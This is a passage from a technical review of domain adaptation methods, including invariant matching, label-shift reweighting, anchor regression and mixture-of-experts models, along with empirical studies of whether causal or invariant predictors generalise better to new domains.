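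If only the coefficients of Y's parents change, it is enough that R and S contain every parent whose coefficient changes and that k is not one of those parents, except at coincidental parameter values. Y must also have a child, because otherwise the covariates would contain no information about the change. If the covariates also shift between domains, at least one child of Y must be unshifted and not descend from a shifted child. If the noise variance of Y changes as well, a relation may still hold for the regression of Y on its parents. In the example, subtracting X_1 from the regression of X_3 on X_1 and X_2 gives this regression. Its means are correct, but the spread around them still varies between domains.

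The method cannot distinguish a change in Y from a change in the child it relies on. Suppose the target domain also changes the equation for X_3 to Y + 2X_1 + N_3. The coefficient on X_1 in the regression of X_3 is then 5, so the method estimates a = 4. Its error is 1.5, compared with 0.75 for the unadjusted source regression.

The search also takes a lot of computation. There are d(2·3^(d−1) − 2^d) triples with R inside S and neither set empty, which is about 383,000 for ten covariates and 143 million for 15. The algorithm scores how well each triple's relation holds across the source domains, keeps the triples that score well and also predict well, and averages their predictions. It has to check both because a triple's relation can hold perfectly and still be useless for prediction, for instance when X_S contains no information about Y and X_R contains none about X_k.

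Du and Xiang simulated 500 linear models with nine variables. Each model had five source domains and five test domains, with 300 data points per domain. Changes in the coefficients ranged from −2 to 2 in the source domains and from −10 to 10 in the test domains. When only Y's equation changed, stabilised regression and anchor regression did no better than ordinary regression, and the matching method beat all three. Its advantage was large when the covariates shifted too. When only the covariates shifted, one version of the matching method did about as well as stabilised regression.

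A further simulation gradually added interventions to the child that was supposed to be unshifted. The median error changed little under mild interventions, but the errors became much more variable. A user with a single target domain could therefore have an error far above the median.

### Reweighting when P(X | Y) is stable

Under label shift, every P(Y | X_S) can change, but P(X | Y) does not. By Bayes' rule,

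P_target(y | x) is proportional to w(y) P_source(y | x), where w(y) = P_target(y) / P_source(y).

We therefore only need the new frequency of each class. Lipton and colleagues showed how to estimate it without target labels. Take any classifier h and compare how often it predicts each class i in the two domains:

P_target(h(X) = i) = Σ_j P_source(h(X) = i, Y = j) w(j).

The left side requires only target covariates, and the probabilities on the right come from labelled source data. This gives one linear equation per class.

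In the pneumonia example, let h predict pneumonia for anyone who coughs. In August, 0.09% of patients cough and have pneumonia, while 9.99% cough without pneumonia. If 14% of patients cough in January, the equations give a weight of 50 for patients with pneumonia and 0.95 for those without. With these weights, the predicted risk of pneumonia for a coughing patient rises from 0.9% to the correct 32%.

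The classifier must separate the classes reasonably well. With 1,000 January patients, the estimated prevalence of 5% has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. If only 15% of pneumonia patients coughed, compared with 10% of others, the standard error would be 19 points and the estimate would be useless.

The same correction works when sampling depends on the domain and the response. The hospital that enrolled only one in nine of the patients without a disease increased the odds of disease in its sample ninefold, but it did not change the distribution of the covariates among the sick or among the healthy, so reweighting can undo the increase.

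### Conditionally invariant components

Often only part of P(X | Y) is stable. A cough may be equally common among pneumonia patients everywhere, while their X-ray images depend on the scanner. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prominent Roles of Conditionally Invariant Components in Domain Adaptation*, study functions φ(X) for which P(φ(X) | Y) is the same in all source and target domains. Their algorithm has three steps:

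1. Train a classifier on several labelled source domains, with a penalty for features whose distribution within a class differs between domains.
2. Estimate the weights w(y) from the classifier's predictions on the target covariates.
3. Train the classifier and its features again with these weights and the same penalty.

The target error rate is at most the sum of three terms: the weighted source error, the error in the weights, and the largest difference within a class between the source and target distributions of φ(X). We cannot measure the third term because it depends on the missing target labels. In a linear model with normally distributed shifts, the source domains can control this term if their number is at least proportional to the number of dimensions in which the covariates shift.

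A popular alternative matches the overall distribution of the features between source and target, without regard to class. Chen and Bühlmann show that in linear models, this matching guarantees a low target error if all covariates are effects of Y and the distribution of Y does not shift. If either condition fails, matching may do no better than using source data alone.

It can also select *label-flipping* features, whose correlation with the response has the opposite sign in the target domain. Suppose both classes are equally common, and a binary feature equals Y in the source domain and 1 − Y in the target domain. The feature equals 1 half the time in both domains, so its distribution doesn't change, but a classifier that predicts Y from it falls from 100% accuracy in the source domain to 0% in the target domain.

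Wu and colleagues therefore match the joint distribution of each new feature and a conditionally invariant component across domains. If the component predicts the class well, the flipped feature agrees with the component in the source domain and disagrees with it in the target domain, so the joint distributions differ.

They tested these methods on simulated data and on images of handwritten digits. In the first simulation below, one class makes up half of the source data but only 10% of the target data. The second simulation contains label-flipping features. The rotation of the digits varies between domains, and a white bar in the corner of the image has a correlation of 0.8 with the label in some domains and −0.8 in others. The numbers are accuracies on the target data, in per cent.

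| Method | Rare class | Flipped features | Digits with a bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| One source domain, no adaptation | 57.4 | 58.9 | 87.8 |
| Matching overall distributions | 62.0 | 34.5 | 91.0 |
| Matching within classes | 75.7 | 81.8 | 89.1 |
| Matching within classes, reweighted | 90.4 | 81.2 | 89.8 |
| Joint matching | 70.6 | 85.4 | 93.5 |
| Trained on target labels | 92.9 | 97.9 | 100.0 |

When there were flipped features, matching overall distributions did worse than guessing, but joint matching did not. The reweighted classifier's 90.4% accuracy in the first column is about what always predicting the common class would achieve. It was only 50.3% accurate on the balanced source data, so it had evidently learned that the other class was rare and almost always predicted the common one.

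### Shifts of limited size

The methods so far try to find something that stays the same however large the shift. If we can bound the shift, we may prefer a predictor that is slightly unstable but more accurate. *Anchor regression*, which Rothenhäusler and colleagues introduced in 2018, minimises

(variance of the residuals within domains) + γ (variance of the mean residual between domains).

With γ = 1, the method is ordinary regression on the pooled data. As γ grows, it approaches instrumental-variable estimation, which makes the mean residuals equal.

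In the schooling example, let c be the distance between the law's effect in the target region and its average effect in the source regions. A predictor with slope b and a fitted intercept has a target error of

(2 − b)² + (1 − b)² + 1 + c²(1 − b)².

The two source regions lie 0.2 on either side of their average, so anchor regression minimises the largest error over all c up to 0.2√γ. We need γ = 25 to guard against shifts up to 1, and γ = 400 for shifts up to 4.

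| Method | Slope | Error, c = 0 | Error, c = 1 | Error, c = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 1.49 | 1.50 | 1.74 | 5.34 |
| Anchor, γ = 25 | 1.33 | 1.56 | 1.67 | 3.33 |
| Anchor, γ = 400 | 1.06 | 1.90 | 1.90 | 1.94 |
| Invariant residuals | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

With γ = 400, anchor regression has slightly lower error than the invariant predictor at every shift up to 4. With γ = 25, its error is much lower for small shifts but is 3.33 at a shift of 4. Subbaswamy and colleagues object that safety-critical applications may not be able to rely on such a bound. But anchor regression allows the domain to act directly on Y or on a latent confounder, as long as the target shift has the same direction as the source shifts.

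If the target domain shifts the covariates in a direction in which the source domains do not differ, the data determine the worst-case error only within a range. This is called *partial identification*. Suppose we have just one source region, and let β be the unknown effect of schooling on earnings. The target error of slope b is then

1.5 + 2(b − 1.5)² + c²(β − b)².

The source data do not determine β. Suppose we know from other studies that β is at least 0.5, and we believe that family background inflates the source slope of 1.5, so β is at most 1.5. For shifts up to 4, the worst-case error of the source regression is then between 1.5 and 17.5, depending on β. A slope of 1 has a worst-case error between 2 and 6, and no other slope has a lower upper bound. Data from a second source region with a different law would let us determine β and, if β is 1, guarantee an error below 2.

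### Invariances shared by only some domains

Each additional source domain can rule out features but cannot make an unstable feature invariant. Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this for learned features in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*. If P(features | Y) is exactly the same in every domain for the best features, adding a domain can never increase the information those features contain about Y. The paper's method therefore requires invariance only within groups of domains, and the model learns the groups.

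Their model, MESSI, passes each image through a shared network and then through six small networks, the *experts*. A *router* sets each expert's weight for that image. During training, a penalty makes an expert's features for a class similar in two domains, mainly when the router gives that expert a high weight for images of that class from both domains. Other penalties encourage the router to concentrate each image's weight on few experts while using all the experts across images, and encourage the experts to differ.

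Across four image benchmarks, MESSI averaged 66.2% accuracy in unseen domains, compared with 64.2% for the best competing mixture of experts and 61.9% for ordinary training of the same type of base network. A comparison of training methods on one of the benchmarks suggests that selective alignment helped only when combined with the two penalties on the router. A mixture without any alignment reached 89.1%, and aligning all domains lowered this to 87.1%. Selective alignment reached 89.0% without the penalties and 90.9% with them, as in the full method.

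Nguyen and colleagues also increased the number of source domains while keeping the total amount of training data fixed. MESSI's accuracy peaked at 75.3% and fell to 73.5% with the largest number of domains. The best version of a method that aligns all domains fell further, from 72.0% to 69.4%. Training MESSI took about 12 times as long as ordinary training of a standard network.

The method works only if the router can identify from an input which group of domains it resembles. This is plausible for photographs and sketches, which look different. It is less plausible for food stamps, because two states may have similar households but different eligibility rules, and a router given only household data cannot determine which rules apply.

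### When to abstain

If none of these assumptions is credible, it may be better not to predict. Graph surgery reports failure when it finds no stable predictor, and the solver of Magliacane and colleagues abstains when it cannot prove that any subset is a separating set. Users also have a reason to abstain when the error is only partially identified and its upper bound is higher than they can accept.

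A classifier built on conditionally invariant components can help detect when another classifier is failing, even without target labels. Wu and colleagues compare how often the two classifiers disagree in each domain. If the class frequencies do not shift, the change in the other classifier's error rate differs from the change in the disagreement rate by at most twice the invariant classifier's source error. For the digits, the invariant classifier was 99.4% accurate on the source data, so the margin is only 1.2 percentage points. In the simulation with flipped features, it was 82.2% accurate, so the margin is about 36 points, which is too wide to be useful.

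The bound can be much tighter for cases where the invariant classifier is confident. If another classifier agrees with it on all of these cases, the other classifier's target error on them is at most three times the invariant classifier's source error on such cases. For example, if the source error is 2%, the target error is at most 6%. A hospital could use the model for these patients and refer the others to a doctor.

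The choice of remedy depends on why no subset is invariant:

| Cause of failure | Possible remedies | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| The frequency of the response changes, but P(X \| Y) does not | Reweighting | Target covariates and an informative classifier |
| The frequency changes, and so do some effects of the response | Conditionally invariant components with reweighting | Several diverse source domains and target covariates |
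| A coefficient in the response's equation changes | Invariant matching | Linear relations, an unshifted child of the response, target covariates |
| An unobserved cause of the response shifts | Graph surgery or anchor regression | An unshifted effect of the response, or a bounded shift in a known direction |
| A cause is measured with error | Invariant residuals | Additive noise and large enough source shifts |
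| A shifted cause shares a latent confounder with the response | Invariant residuals, anchor regression or graph surgery | Source shifts in the cause, or a recorded mediator or effect |
| Sampling depends on the domain and the response | Reweighting | The sampling rates, or target covariates |
| Groups of domains follow different relations | Mixture of experts | Inputs that reveal the group |

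## How invariant and causal predictors perform on real data

All these methods assume something about what the domains share, and source data alone cannot confirm that assumption. Trials on real data show how often such assumptions hold. The largest trial found no benefit from restricting a model to causes of the response, but an experiment with a physical device found a clear benefit from restricting it to an invariant subset.

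### Sixteen tasks with natural domains

*Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) compares predictors on 16 yes-or-no tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. The datasets range from about 8,000 people in a voting survey to 5.9 million in a task about public health insurance.

They sorted each task's features with the help of published research, government sources and a medical practitioner. *Causal* features almost certainly influence the response, and it is hard to argue that the response influences them. The *arguably causal* set adds features that plausibly influence the response, or that both influence it and are influenced by it. *Anti-causal* features are effects of the response. In the diabetes task, for example, education and former smoking are causal, while high blood pressure is anti-causal. Obesity and diet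 are arguably causal because people with diabetes often change their habits.

Six of the tasks show how much the feature sets differ in size:

| Task | Source domains | Target domain | All features | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food stamps | Eight US regions | East South Central | 28 | 25 | 12 |
| Income | Eight US regions | New England | 23 | 15 | 4 |
| Unemployment | High-school diploma or more | No diploma | 26 | 21 | 11 |
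| Diabetes | White | Other races | 25 | 17 | 4 |
| High blood pressure | Normal weight or underweight | Overweight or obese | 18 | 14 | 5 |
| Death in hospital | Other insurance | Medicare | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |

For each feature set, Nastl and Hardt tuned 12 to 23 learning methods on source data, trying 50 settings per method. They kept the version of each method that was most accurate on held-out source data, then measured its accuracy in the target domain.

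In all 16 tasks, models with all the features had the highest accuracy in both the source and target domains, to within error bars. The arguably causal set came next, and the causal set did worst. In seven tasks, models with only causal features did little more than predict the more common answer for everyone.

In the published plots, the target accuracies of all the predictors, including one that always gives the same answer, span roughly 20 percentage points for income, two for death in hospital, and one each for diabetes and unemployment. When most people do not have the condition, always predicting "no" is usually right, so a better feature set can raise accuracy only slightly.

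Causal features did not reduce the drop in accuracy between domains either. In seven tasks, the drop was significantly smaller with all the features than with only the causal ones. The causal features gave the smaller drop only for death in hospital, because the model using them predicted that every patient would survive. The drop is a poor measure of invariance, though, because even an invariant predictor can be less accurate in one domain than in another.

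Five tasks had anti-causal features. On their own, these features predicted no better than a constant in the source domains, and in two tasks they predicted extremely badly in the target domain. But adding them to the causal features raised target accuracy in all five tasks. This fits the theory of the stable blanket, in which effects of the response help prediction as long as the domain does not shift them much.

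### Causal discovery and causal learning methods

The experts may have chosen the wrong features, so Nastl and Hardt also used algorithms to select them. They ran invariant causal prediction on the six tasks with enough source domains and a manageable number of features. It rejected every set it tested in four of them (food stamps, income, college completion and hospital readmission), and it found no causes for voting. For unemployment it returned two features, but one of them, whether the person had worked in the previous week, is more plausibly an effect of being unemployed than a cause.

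Two algorithms that learn causal graphs from conditional independences did little better. The PC algorithm, which assumes no latent confounders, found parents of the response in four of 14 tasks, and FCI, which allows for them, found parents in one. Both selected high blood pressure as a cause of diabetes, although the experts had classified it as an effect. No algorithm selected variables that predicted better than the arguably causal set.

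Other methods learn a representation of the features instead of selecting some of them. *Invariant risk minimisation* looks for a representation for which the same classifier is best in every source domain. *Risk extrapolation* penalises differences in error between source domains. Nastl and Hardt tested these two methods and three related ones on eight tasks, and none did better than a standard model trained on the arguably causal features.

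The tuning may have put these methods at a disadvantage. A strong invariance penalty usually lowers accuracy in the source domains, so tuning by source accuracy favours weak penalties. But without target labels, users have no obviously better way to set the penalty.

### Checks on the choice of features

To see whether a single misclassified feature could explain the results, Nastl and Hardt removed each causal feature in turn, and added each remaining feature in turn to the arguably causal set. They also tried 500 random subsets in each of 14 tasks. They trained about 468,000 models for these and other tests, on top of 42,000 for the main comparison. Switching to balanced accuracy, which gives both classes equal weight, did not change the conclusions.

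Only one task produced subsets that clearly beat the full set. The task is to predict whether a pupil will answer a question correctly in an online learning tool, and the target domain consists of ten schools that are not in the training data. All of these subsets left out the skill that the question tests, such as rounding. This feature is almost certainly a cause of the response, so the result does not favour causal predictors. The mix of skills differs greatly between the source and target schools, and a model may extrapolate badly to skills that are rare in its training data.

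The 500 random subsets are a limited check because they could easily miss a set that drops one or two unstable features and keeps the rest. The income task has about 8.4 million subsets, and only 277 of them leave out two features or fewer. If every subset is equally likely, a sample of 500 has less than a 2% chance of including one of these 277. A separate test partly fills this gap by removing non-causal and anti-causal features one at a time. For income, removing marital status or insurance through an employer significantly lowered target accuracy.

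### A light tunnel with a chosen shift

Kühne and colleagues tested stabilised classification in a light tunnel with a pair of sensors at each of three positions. Light passes through two polarising filters before it reaches the third pair, and a small infrared lamp sits above that pair. The response Y is 1 if the infrared reading at the first position exceeds a threshold. The covariates are the three colour settings and the four readings at the second and third positions.

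The device first measures Y. A computer then sets the lamp and one of the filters according to Y, and the device takes the other readings. This makes the third pair of readings an effect of Y, and the experimenters control how it depends on Y. They leave the lamp and filter alone in one source domain, and in the other two they brighten the lamp and turn the filter by 20 or 50 degrees whenever Y is 1. The lamp raises the infrared reading more than the filter lowers it, so a high infrared reading at the third position strongly predicts Y = 1 in the source data.

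Kühne and colleagues trained classifiers on 10,000 points from each source domain. A simulated opponent, the follower, then chose among up to 49 interventions to keep the average prediction low. Some strengthen the source pattern, some switch off the lamp or the filter, and some reverse the pattern by brightening the lamp when Y is 0.

The correct graph was uncertain even for this device. Kühne and colleagues found that readings at the first and second positions usually remained dependent given the colour settings, and they suspect a latent confounder, such as background light, that affects all the sensors. With such a confounder, the stable blanket includes the second pair of sensors as well as the colour settings, whereas one might infer only the colour settings from the partial information that the device's builders publish about the causes of each reading. The confounder does not prevent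 separation, because none of the sensor readings among the covariates causes Y, and leaving out the third pair blocks the path from the domain to Y.

Stabilised classification selected the set with the second pair of sensors. In a reference domain between the source domains, a classifier that used only the colours, which are the causes of Y, had a higher error than classifiers that also used the second pair. The causes alone also predicted worse than a larger set in the 16 tabular tasks.

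### How the ranking depends on the size of the intervention

Kühne and colleagues ordered the 49 interventions by their distance from the reference domain and let the follower choose among the nearest 1, 2, 5, 12 or 24. Stabilised classification had the lowest error when the follower could choose among at least five interventions. The classifier that used all the variables had the highest error when there were many to choose from, and it was the only one whose average prediction the follower could lower substantially.

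The invariant subset could win without a complete reversal. Two of the five nearest interventions turn the filter but leave the lamp off, which removes the rise in the infrared reading that came with Y = 1 in the source data. The first intervention that reverses the pattern is the fourteenth nearest, so the follower could choose a reversal only from the list of 24. Even that list left out the 25 most distant interventions, which include the strongest reversals.

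Simulations with a known graph show the same crossover more clearly. In a linear model, the predictor that used all the variables did well when interventions were weak, but its error rose sharply as they grew stronger. The predictors that used only the parents of Y or only the stable blanket had constant error, and the stable blanket's was lower. In the nonlinear simulations, the stable blanket's error rose slightly. About 80% of that rise occurred because the follower moved the covariates to regions where Y is harder to predict, and the rest came from errors in the fitted regression.

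### Are the shifts in the tabular tasks too mild?

The most obvious explanation for the different results is that the tabular domains differ less from each other than the follower's chosen domain differs from the source domains. Nastl and Hardt tested this on simulated data by shifting the causes, the effects, the merely correlated features, the confounders or the response itself by up to ten times the standard deviation of the noise. Using all the features worked best, except under strong shifts that affected only the effects of the response, where using only the causal features worked better.

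This shows that mild shifts could produce the tabular results, but not that the real shifts are mild. Nastl and Hardt also measured the shifts in the real tasks, but the scores are hard to compare. Their score for changes in P(Y | X) ranges from 0.01 for lead levels in children's blood to 47 billion for the length of intensive-care stays, probably because it depends on the features' scales and number. For unemployment the score is 13 million, even though accuracy fell by only one or two percentage points.

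At least one shift is large. Judging by the score for changes in P(Y), the share of people with public health insurance differs by about 41 percentage points between people with and without a disability. But this is a change in the distribution of the response, and restricting a model to causal predictors does not protect it from that change if disability directly affects eligibility.

The yeast and mouse experiments fit the same pattern. The subset search avoided severe errors on yeast genes chosen because ordinary regression predicted them badly. On randomly chosen mouse measurements, the method of Magliacane and colleagues did no better than its baseline.

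### Missing causes and direct effects of the domain

A set of causes is guaranteed to be invariant only if it contains all the parents of the response, or at least blocks every path from the domain to the response. The causal features for income are age, sex, race and place of birth, which leaves out education, occupation and working hours because income may also influence them. If regions differ in education, people who match on these four features will have different incomes in different regions. The causal set is then not invariant, so its failure is not evidence against the theory.

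The results partly support this explanation. Adding the arguably causal features improved predictions, and in 15 of the 16 tasks the drop in accuracy was then indistinguishable from the drop with all the features. However, this larger set may include effects of the response, and it never beat the full set. The study tests the practical advice to use features that experts believe to be causes, but it does not test the subset search of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues or stabilised regression, which look for the most predictive source-invariant sets.

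When the variable that defines the domains affects the response directly, no subset of the other features is invariant. This is often the case in these tasks. In the blood pressure task, weight defines the domains, and being overweight raises blood pressure. In the unemployment task, education defines the domains, and lacking a diploma can make it harder to find work.

Recording the reason domains differ does not always help. The food stamps data include each household's state, which the experts list as a cause. Conditioning on state accounts in principle for differences in eligibility rules, but the target region's states never occur in the source data, so a model cannot learn their rules. The income task has the same problem.

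The rejections by invariant causal prediction are further evidence, but not proof, that invariance fails. The college task has 118 features, too many to search every subset, so the rejection covers only the sets that remained after screening. The samples are also so large that the tests can detect trivial differences. For income, the algorithms used about 121,000 people from eight regions. If the regions were equally large, a t-test at the 5% level would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.03 residual standard deviations between two of them. Ignoring a difference of this size would increase the squared error by only about 0.1%. A set can therefore fail the test and still be stable enough for prediction. This may also have happened when Kostin and colleagues' test rejected all 512 subsets in their gene data.

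Nastl and Hardt give a more general reason to doubt that causal relations are the same everywhere. Smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee, but much less in California. They note that social scientists regard such variation as normal. In a causal graph, either the region acts on the response or it changes an unrecorded variable that affects how much class size matters.

### What accuracy leaves out

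The two studies also measure success differently. Nastl and Hardt count correct yes-or-no answers, while Kühne and colleagues compute the squared error of predicted probabilities. Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk for a group of people whose risk in the target domain is 30%. It answers "no" for all of them, which is still the best answer and is right 70% of the time. But its squared error is 0.25, whereas predicting 30% would give 0.21. A transfer bias can therefore leave accuracy unchanged and still matter to a doctor or an insurer who uses the probabilities.

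Nastl and Hardt suggest that using all the features may work well because the domains are positive reweightings of one another, which would make the best classifier in one domain the best in all. This is true if the weights depend only on the covariates, which is ordinary covariate shift, but it can fail if they depend on the response. In the pneumonia example, the best guess for a coughing patient is "no pneumonia" when the prevalence is 5%, but "pneumonia" when it is 20%, because the patient's risk is then 69%.

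The guarantees for invariant predictors also concern the worst of many possible domains, whereas each tabular task has a single target domain. Causal features won in none of the 16 tasks, but even if these were a random sample of real applications, causal features could still win in up to 17% of applications, at the 95% confidence level. In the light tunnel, the follower searches for a domain that suits it. This is closer to applications in which people react to a model, such as credit scoring, than to moving a model from one region to another.

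### Can the usual benchmarks reward invariance?

Doubts about invariance on standard benchmarks go back to DomainBed, a 2020 study by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz. They compared domain generalisation methods on images under the same tuning rules and found that none systematically beat ordinary training on the pooled data. In 2023, Gardner and colleagues found much the same for tabular data with TableShift, the benchmark that supplied 14 of the 16 tasks.

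Some later methods do better on images. Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, note that ensembles, which combine several trained networks or average a network's weights over the course of training, beat ordinary training by a large margin. They argue that invariance-based methods aim for conditions that would guarantee success but that nobody can verify with a few source domains, and that in doing so these methods may discard information every successful predictor needs. Their own method aligns the domains while trying to preserve this information, and it outperformed its competitors in all their experiments. MESSI, the mixture of experts that requires invariance only within groups of domains, also beat ordinary training.

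The assumptions of Vuong and colleagues may explain why ordinary training is so hard to beat on images. In their model, a causal factor, such as the shape of an object, determines the distribution of the response, while an environmental factor, such as the background, affects only the image. They assume that the image reveals everything about the causal factor that matters for the response. P(Y | image) is therefore the same in every domain, so the whole image is invariant, and ordinary training with enough data finds the right predictor wherever the source images cover the target images. An invariance method can help only with images that the source data do not cover, such as a known animal against a new background.

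The same reasoning applies to tabular data. If P(Y | X) is stable, the full set of features is an invariant subset, and an ideal search would select it. The theory then predicts that a model using all the features will perform best. Leaving features out can improve benchmark results only if some feature's relation to the response changes enough to outweigh the information it carries, while the other features' relation to the response stays stable.

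Nastl and Hardt agree that their results do not contradict the theory, but they conclude that its advocates now have to produce real datasets in which causal methods succeed. They suggest two candidates. One is the pneumonia model that would have treated asthma as a sign of low risk. The other uses intensive-care records from a hospital that changed its information system in 2008. Models trained on the raw records from 2001 and 2002 became much less accurate after the change, but predictions stayed surprisingly accurate when researchers grouped different measurements of the same bodily quantity into clinical concepts. The stable predictor came from combining features, without searching for a subset to leave out.
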